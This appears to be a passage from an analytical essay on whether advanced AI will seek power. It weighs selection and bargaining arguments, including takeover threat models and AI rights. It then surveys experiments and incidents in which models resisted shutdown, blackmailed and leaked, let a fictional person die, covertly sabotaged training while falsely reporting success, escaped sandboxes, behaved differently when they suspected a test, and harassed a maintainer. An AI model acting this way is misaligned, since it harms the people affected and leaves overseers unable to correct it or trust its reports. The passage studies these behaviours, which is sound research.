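The direction of selection can easily change, however. If inspectors find and remove one in ten of the rule-breaking copies in each round, the design's share falls to about 0.005 per cent over the same 94 rounds. The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to apply natural selection outside biology, makes this exact. If copies resemble their originals perfectly, the change in the average level of a trait is:

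Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here *z* is the level of the trait, such as a tendency to seek power, *w* is the number of copies a system leaves, and w̄ is the average of *w*. The covariance is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. Lewontin's three conditions don't determine its sign for power-seeking.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their main objection on this gap. They accept that AI systems may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but point out that farm animals and pets do too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from breeding. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to copy, and they will usually try to remove those that seem selfish or deceitful. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks moves from a broad sense of natural selection, which includes breeding,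 to conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

They note two other differences between AI development and evolution in the wild. Engineers can redesign a system completely instead of waiting for small random changes, and they borrow ideas from competitors, so traits don't pass only from parent to offspring.

An intelligent AI might work out what its developers were selecting for and pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI already has selfish goals, which the argument from selection was supposed to explain. Natural selection could produce such goals only if selfishness built up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it. They accept that deceptive AI could be dangerous for other reasons.

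The comparison with breeding is only partly reassuring, because breeders can want dangerous traits. People have bred some dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that armies may select AI systems for their ability to kill. Buyers may also want an AI that harms somebody else. An airline with unsafe planes will lose passengers, but a café owner might welcome a robot that gets the best beans by cheating the café next door. Customers would then select for AIs that seek power on their behalf. Hendrycks adds that an AI can succeed by only appearing useful.

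Both sides agree about what would happen if people lost control of how AI systems are copied. Boudry and Friederich compare systems that reproduce without supervision to animals that go feral, and say that competition among such systems for money and computing power could gravely endanger society. Even then, selection might not be blind, because intelligent systems could plan their own development. Boudry later wrote in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that instrumental convergence relies on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation. The argument from selection doesn't depend on those assumptions, but it requires a reason to think people will stop choosing which systems survive, or will choose badly.

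### Whether good values can compete

In a separate talk, Carlsmith asked whether good values would survive long competition even if developers could give AI systems any values they liked. Agents that care about beauty or preventing suffering might lose to "locust-like" agents that care only about growth and power. This is similar to Lotka's argument that selection favours organisms that capture more energy, except that here the competition is between values.

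One answer is that an agent with better values can copy the locust's strategy. It can grow as fast as possible now and spend its resources on beauty later, as the three investors did with their boat, paintings and wine. Researchers call this "strategy-stealing".

It works less well if an agent cares about what happens along the way. Suppose two civilisations start with equal resources. One grows by 10 per cent a year, and the other by 8 per cent because it spends the difference on making its people happy. After a century, the first has about 86 per cent of their combined resources. The second may still be content, since it has about 2,200 times its starting resources and its people have been happy throughout. It has a serious problem only if the first can use its larger share to take what the second has.

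### Trade and its limits

An AI that wants resources might be able to buy them. Economists' best-known argument for trade is comparative advantage, which applies even if one side is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or inspect 20 cafés in an hour, while a person can write one report or inspect one café. An inspection takes the AI as long as writing five reports, but takes the person only as long as writing one. If the AI gives the person three reports for each inspection, both end up two reports better off.

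This shows that trading with people is better for the AI than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking what they have. Suppose the land and electricity that support one person could run another copy of the AI. By taking them, the AI would gain 100 reports an hour, compared with two from trade.

Taking things by force also has costs. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon explained why two rational states should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to war, because war destroys some of what they are fighting over. We can apply this to an AI and humanity, assuming that both have linear utility:

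| | Hard fight | Easy fight |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's chance of winning everything that is left | 80% | 99.9% |
| Resources that the fight destroys | 20% | 0.1% |
| The AI's expected share from fighting | 64% | 99.8% |
| Humanity's expected share from fighting | 16% | 0.1% |
| Shares for humanity that both sides prefer to fighting | 16% to 36% | 0.1% to 0.2% |

Peace is better for both sides in each case. But when the AI can win easily, it would accept no deal that leaves humanity more than about 0.2 per cent. Deals can also fail because one side doesn't know how strong the other is or doesn't trust it to keep its word. People might reasonably worry, for example, that an AI would break a deal once it became stronger.

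### Rights for AI systems

In their 2024 article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed a legal solution to this lack of trust. They argue that people and AI systems with conflicting goals will by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They recommend giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Both sides could then gain from many small trades, and each would have something to lose if the peace ended. Salib and Goldstein think that merely protecting AI systems from needless harm would do little to prevent conflict.

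As a hypothetical example, suppose two sides each get 3 points a year if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single year, attacking is better whatever the other side does. But suppose they meet every year, an attack ends the peace for good, and both value each year's points at 90% of the previous year's. Keeping the peace is then worth 30 points in total, while attacking first is worth only 14, because the attacker gets 5 points in the first year and 1 in every later year.

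But if one successful attack leaves the other side unable to respond, the attacker gets 5 points every year, which is worth 50, so it attacks. Rights can make peace more valuable, but they can't keep the peace by themselves if one side can win permanently with little loss. Rights would be most useful while people and AI systems still have similar power, or while many AI systems want the law to protect them from one another. In the second case, an AI that broke its contracts with people might lose the trust of other AI systems too.

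AI systems could also gradually gain nearly all the world's wealth through lawful trade if they worked better and more cheaply than people. People would have avoided a violent takeover but could still lose control of their future. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on what the AI systems did with their wealth and whether people kept enough to live well.

### When one agent's gain is another's loss

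Some kinds of power are easier to share than others. A robot can learn a faster route to the café without anyone else losing that knowledge, but if it takes the only battery charger, nobody else can use the charger. Control over the robot's off switch is even harder to share. In Tarsney's example of friends choosing a pizza, the friends could all have absolute power over the choice only because each would give way to the others.

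How far ahead agents look also matters. While an economy is growing, people and AI systems can both become richer. But over a very long period, the supply of matter and energy within reach may be almost fixed, so more for one agent would mean less for the others. Turnpike theory suggests that patient agents with different goals would then want many of the same resources.

Even then, one agent's loss may be much smaller than another's gain. Suppose an AI with linear utility controls everything and people have the easily satisfied utility function from earlier. Giving people 1 per cent of all resources lowers the AI's utility by 0.01 and raises theirs from 0 to 0.91. The AI would do this if it gave their utility 2 per cent as much weight as its own. If it gave their utility no weight, it would keep everything unless people could resist or offer it something in return.

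We may also be wrong about which kinds of power an AI would want. Wang (2025, *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?*) points out that most arguments assume that advanced AI systems will understand the world much as people do. Without that assumption, it is unclear whether they would seek money, political influence or any other familiar kind of power. This could reduce conflict if an AI wanted something people had no use for. But Wang warns that an AI with a different understanding of the world might discover kinds of power nobody has thought of, which would be harder to guard against.

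Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, uses nation-states to argue that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction. States seek power and often harm one another's interests, but they don't usually try to destroy all their competitors. Like Thorstad, Svarc argues that wanting some power isn't enough to predict catastrophe, which requires something close to the catastrophic pursuit claim.

Svarc was responding to a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are sympathetic to the point but doubt the comparison with states. States keep the peace partly because each can do serious damage to the others, but people may not be able to do much damage to a superintelligent AI. Cappelen and colleagues also think states could well cause a catastrophe over the thousands of years their paper covers. For their argument to work, instrumental convergence only has to make AI systems a few percentage points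 less likely to have safe goals.

They also discuss whether people would be safer with many superintelligent AI systems than with one. Suppose that each AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. With a single AI, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of getting everything and otherwise gets nothing. With a large number, about a tenth will share human values, and if all the AI systems bargain instead of fighting, that tenth might secure about 10 per cent of all resources for humanity. For people who are easy to satisfy, a guaranteed 10 per cent is far better than a 10 per cent chance of everything. Under the earlier utility function, the guaranteed share is worth 0.99 and the gamble is worth 0.10.

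Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons why this might not work. The AI systems might fight, or the hostile ones might destroy humanity before the friendly ones could stop them. The friendly systems might also be less capable, because making an AI safe could use resources that would otherwise improve its abilities. If so, they would have less to bargain with, and humanity's share could be much smaller than 10 per cent.

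## What AI agents have done in experiments and incidents

Since 2025, researchers have tested some of these arguments on real AI agents. These are language models connected to tools, such as an email account or a computer's command line, that let them act as well as write. In most of the experiments, staying switched on or getting something forbidden would help the agent finish its task.

An agent that blocks its own off switch may have reasoned that staying on would help it achieve its goal, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. It may instead be imitating robots in stories, or following a habit from training that rewarded it for finishing tasks. It may also have misread its instructions and thought the switch was part of a puzzle.

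### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems. Each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

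Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4 each resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when they added that it should shut down even if this interrupted its task, and in 2 per cent when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

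A team at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's written reasoning. They concluded that the reasoning showed uncertainty about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. Even with advance warning, the model failed to comply immediately in 16 per cent of runs. In most of those, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. When the team specified that shutdown came first and explained how to carry it out, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so even when they told it they would wipe it and install a newer model. The same wording removed the resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

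The DeepMind team also asked the models to shut down only after finishing the problems, and all three complied every time. This is what we would expect if the models resist shutdown in order to finish the task. The team found no sign that staying on was itself a goal for the models.

A learned habit could explain the results almost as well. Developers train reasoning models on large numbers of problems that a program marks automatically, and a model might keep working as if its answers will be marked, without working out what shutdown would prevent. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by telling the model that another system will finish the problems. A model whose only goal is to get the problems solved would then have little reason to resist shutdown, but one with a habit of finishing might resist anyway.

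Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but gives several reasons not to infer that they would resist if it led to catastrophe. The experiment used a single task in which resistance harmed nobody, much of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions could remove it. A proponent of instrumental convergence can reply that the models recognised that staying on was useful but gave more weight to a clear order. Developers can't write such an order for every useful but unwanted step an agent might think of, and the DeepMind team didn't expect their wording to work everywhere.

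The experiments therefore support a narrow version of the pursuit claim. Some models will protect their own operation when a task seems to require it and nobody has clearly told them whether finishing the task or allowing shutdown matters more. The experiments don't show what these models would sacrifice to stay on, which is what the catastrophic pursuit claim is about.

### Blackmail and leaked documents

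In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested sixteen models from several developers under more pressure. Each model played "Alex", an AI system that managed a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In one scenario, Alex received information that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In another, a competitor asked Alex for confidential defence blueprints.

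The researchers varied whether Alex faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with a goal they had given it, such as serving American interests. They ran each combination 100 times per model. These are some of the results:

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
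| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the models faced neither a threat nor a conflict, none blackmailed anyone, and a model leaked documents in only one run. The models were therefore responding to the threat or the conflict, not just misusing whatever they found in the emails.

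GPT-4.1's behaviour comes closest to what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. It blackmailed the executive when being replaced would have stopped it from pursuing its goal. When the researchers gave it no goal and said that its replacement had the same priorities, it never blackmailed him. This fits Bostrom's exception for agents whose copies can carry on their work.

Claude Opus 4's behaviour is harder to explain, because it used blackmail in 86 per cent of runs even when its replacement had the same priorities. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes doubted what the executive said about the new system. At other times they treated self-preservation as important in itself, or invented an ethical rule that allowed it. Anthropic suspects several causes. One may have been imitation, since a story about a secret affair, a deadline and a machine about to be replaced resembles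 a lot of fiction.

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, in four opposing pairs, and it leaked documents under all of them. The rate ranged from 2 per cent when it had to put ethical principles first to 84 per cent when it had to promote individual autonomy. Opposite goals led to the same harmful act, but leaking gave the model no extra influence or protection. The result therefore supports the claim that models will harm an employer to pursue a goal more than the claim that their goals converge on power.

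Anthropic deliberately left the models with few alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had failed to change the executive's mind and that the board could not be reached. The researchers also repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They report that models preferred ethical methods when these were available. In Sharadin's terms, the models had a reason to blackmail someone *rather than fail*, but perhaps not rather than ask politely. These results therefore support the pursuit claim mainly for agents that have run out of acceptable options.

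Another scenario tested how much harm a model would accept, which is relevant to the catastrophic pursuit claim. The executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and Alex could cancel the call to the emergency services. Of the ten models whose results Anthropic reported, DeepSeek-R1 let him die in 94 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65 per cent and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. Anthropic calls the set-up extremely contrived, and letting one fictional person die is very different from disempowering humanity. But the results suggest that several leading models of 2025 had no firm rule against killing.

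### How much instructions change

Direct orders worked less well in these scenarios than in the maths test. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent. When the researchers forbade leaking in a scenario that combined a goal conflict with a threat of replacement, the rate fell only from 96 to 75 per cent. This may be because these orders didn't include instructions for what to do if they conflicted with the model's main goal, as the most effective orders in the shutdown tests did.

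*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) measured how far a short addition to the prompt could increase or reduce such behaviour. The study used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios on topics such as shutdown, self-replication and avoiding monitoring. One addition told the model to put its objective first and keep control of the resources it needed. The other told it to accept human control and forbade deception and resistance to shutdown. Another AI model judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed the behaviour being tested.

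Hoscilowicz tested three versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model, in two sizes. The base version was trained only to continue text, the "Instruct" version was trained further to follow instructions, and the "Thinking" version is built for long reasoning.

| Qwen3 version | With encouragement | With prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Small, base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| Small, Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| Small, Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
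| Large, base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| Large, Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Large, Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

Training the models to follow instructions made them easier to steer in both directions. With the prohibition, the larger trained models also did no worse than the smaller ones, which counts against the idea that more capable models are always harder to control. Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into differences of a few percentage points. The gap between 2.8 and 4.2 per cent, for example, amounts to about one answer.

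If training a model to reason and complete tasks makes it more prone to instrumental goals, the Thinking versions should score higher than the Instruct versions. The small Thinking model did, with both the encouragement and the prohibition. But the large one scored lower with the encouragement and only about one answer higher with the prohibition, so there is no consistent pattern.

The high rates with encouragement mostly show that the models follow instructions, because the prompt asked them to protect their ability to act. The study didn't test prompts with neither addition, so it doesn't show what the models do by default. The models also answered in writing, and a model that endorses copying itself might not do it. The results fit the usefulness claim best, because a model that has to put its objective first can readily identify the means on Bostrom's list. Being so easy to steer is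 also a problem in models that anyone can download, since a malicious user can encourage the behaviour as easily as a developer can forbid it.

### Sabotage in a fictional laboratory

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic has since made substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. They looked for new failures by writing simulated workplace scenarios and having an AI auditor play them out with newer models.

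In one scenario, a research agent works on a fictional project to train a model in a way that removes some of the model's capacity for introspection. The agent finds messages showing that it has already objected and that the project leader responded by limiting where it can post. In this role, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the training run, the team would notice and restart it. It secretly disabled the change instead and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked directly.

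Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, 11 of them covertly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did in their combined 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 runs but told the team about it.

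Gemini's choice of secrecy over open resistance is a clear case of means-ends reasoning. However, its aim was to protect another model from a change it considered wrong, and it didn't gain resources or prolong its own operation. The messages also showed it objecting on principle in the past, so it may have been continuing to play that character. Lynch and colleagues add that they searched for failures and developed this scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the rates don't rank models fairly. The results support the pursuit claim only to the extent that taking a decision away from people counts as seeking power.

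### Agents that shared a computer

Several independent copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model were running at the company with shared computing resources. A faulty set-up led many of them to shut down the others and try to avoid being shut down themselves, in some cases by disguising their own programs. Some wrongly attributed the shutdowns to an automatic safety filter.

Nobody gave these agents a story about a threatened machine to act out, so imitation is a less likely explanation than in the blackmail tests. The simplest explanation is that each copy was trying to finish its work and treated the others as obstacles. As in Harris's experiments, the copies competed even though their final goals didn't conflict. This is good evidence for a limited pursuit claim, since the agents sought both survival and resources. But a habit of clearing away anything that interferes with a task could produce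 the same behaviour, and the agents were competing with other programs, not trying to take control from people.

### Leaving a weakened sandbox

Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to limit what a program can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened one to see whether its models would use credentials or files from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card in which Anthropic describes its tests of Mythos 5.2, lists sandbox escapes under section 6.5.1. The news site Help Net Security reported these rates in November 2026:

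| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement. The improvement matters beyond the few organisations with access to Mythos because the publicly available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

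Mythos 5.2 took the outside files about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5, although the files were presumably equally useful to both. The usefulness claim therefore can't explain the difference. Mythos 5.2 is also more capable, so greater capability doesn't inevitably lead a model to take whatever would help it. The most likely explanation is that the models learned different things in training. Mythos 5.2 passed over useful options, which Carlsmith calls a "delicate dance", in about 97 per cent of scenarios, although it may not have noticed every opportunity.

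However, training may have taught the model only to avoid leaving sandboxes that look like this one, rather than to respect limits in general. A broad assessment can also miss a specific weakness. Anthropic's automated assessment of Mythos 5 at release found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8, but the model later went outside the weakened sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios.

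A 3.1 per cent risk is not negligible for an agent that gets many opportunities. If each opportunity carried that risk independently, the agent would have about an even chance of crossing the line at least once in 22 opportunities. Real sandboxes probably offer fewer opportunities, though, than one that Anthropic weakened on purpose.

These tests mainly concern access that helps with the task at hand. In that setting, they support the pursuit claim for Mythos 5 but weaken any version of it that covers capable agents regardless of training. They don't show whether a model would try to gain lasting control if it had a good chance of succeeding.

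### When a model suspects a test

A low rate is less reassuring if the model behaved well because it thought it was being tested. Anthropic examined this in 2025 by asking Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether the blackmail scenario was real. In 500 runs, the model called it a test 65 per cent of the time and real 21 per cent. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5 per cent of the runs it called a test and 55.1 per cent of those it called real. The researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what it "believes".

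Newer models seem to suspect more often that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined its models' internal workings for cases in which suspicion of a test affected a real choice. Anthropic found such cases in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases.

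cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this suspicion makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. We can see why this matters by assuming the worst, that the model never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test. All its violations would then come from the remaining runs:

| Share of runs with suspicion | Rate of violations in the other runs |
|---|---|
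| None | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 96% | About 78% |

These are illustrations, not estimates, because both levels of suspicion come from other tests, and a model can consider that something might be a test without believing that it is. But they show how the same 3.1 per cent could come from a model that is nearly always restrained or from one that is restrained mainly when it suspects it is being tested.

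The audit figures do suggest that suspicion alone didn't cause the improvement since Mythos 5. If 35 per cent of Mythos 5's runs involved suspicion, as with Mythos 5.1, and suspicion always prevented violations, a rise to 43 per cent would have lowered the violation rate only from 39 to about 34 per cent. With the 96 per cent figure, suspicion could explain much more of the drop.

Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave well. In the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of its 20 runs, and covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. There are too few runs to show a difference, but the results don't support the idea that it behaved better when it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

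### Incidents on real systems

A model can also do harm when it mistakenly believes a situation is only a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of text. TechSpot reports that the incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

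The company later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had connected the environment to the internet by mistake. The models were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. METR, which evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and to further transcripts.

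These four incidents are weak evidence for instrumental convergence, because the models' task was to break into computers and they had false information about whose computers they were. That misunderstanding explains much of what happened, but not all of it, since a model could have noticed that its target was real. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic as saying that only the most recent of the models noticed this and stopped without being told. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases, but if newer models are better at noticing and stopping, that is another sign that the behaviour depends on training.

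Nine days before Anthropic's first report, OpenAI had disclosed a different kind of incident, in which several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. According to McKerchar's account for the security company Sophos, *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an OpenAI test agent reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. McKerchar sees this mainly as a failure of containment. That is a sensible lesson for security teams, but it doesn't explain why the agent left the test environment. Breaking out of a closed environment fits means-ends reasoning better than being connected to the internet by mistake does, and it supports the pursuit claim with respect to access.

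In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. An accidental connection therefore can't explain the actions, although the model may still have misjudged what the testers allowed.

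An agent has also tried to pressure a person outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues describe how a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, widely used software for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This looks like means-ends reasoning, since the attack served the agent's aim of getting its code accepted, but the agent may have been imitating the angry posts people write about rejected work. Either way, it sought to influence one person's decision about one piece of code.

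Rule-breaking in ordinary use seems to be rare and similarly limited in its aims. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes incidents in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored, or fewer than 100 in a million. It judges that the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases and not to pursue a goal of its own, and it found no long-term deception or evasion of oversight. An outside tester also saw the model use a flaw in a sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, which Anthropic rated low-severity.
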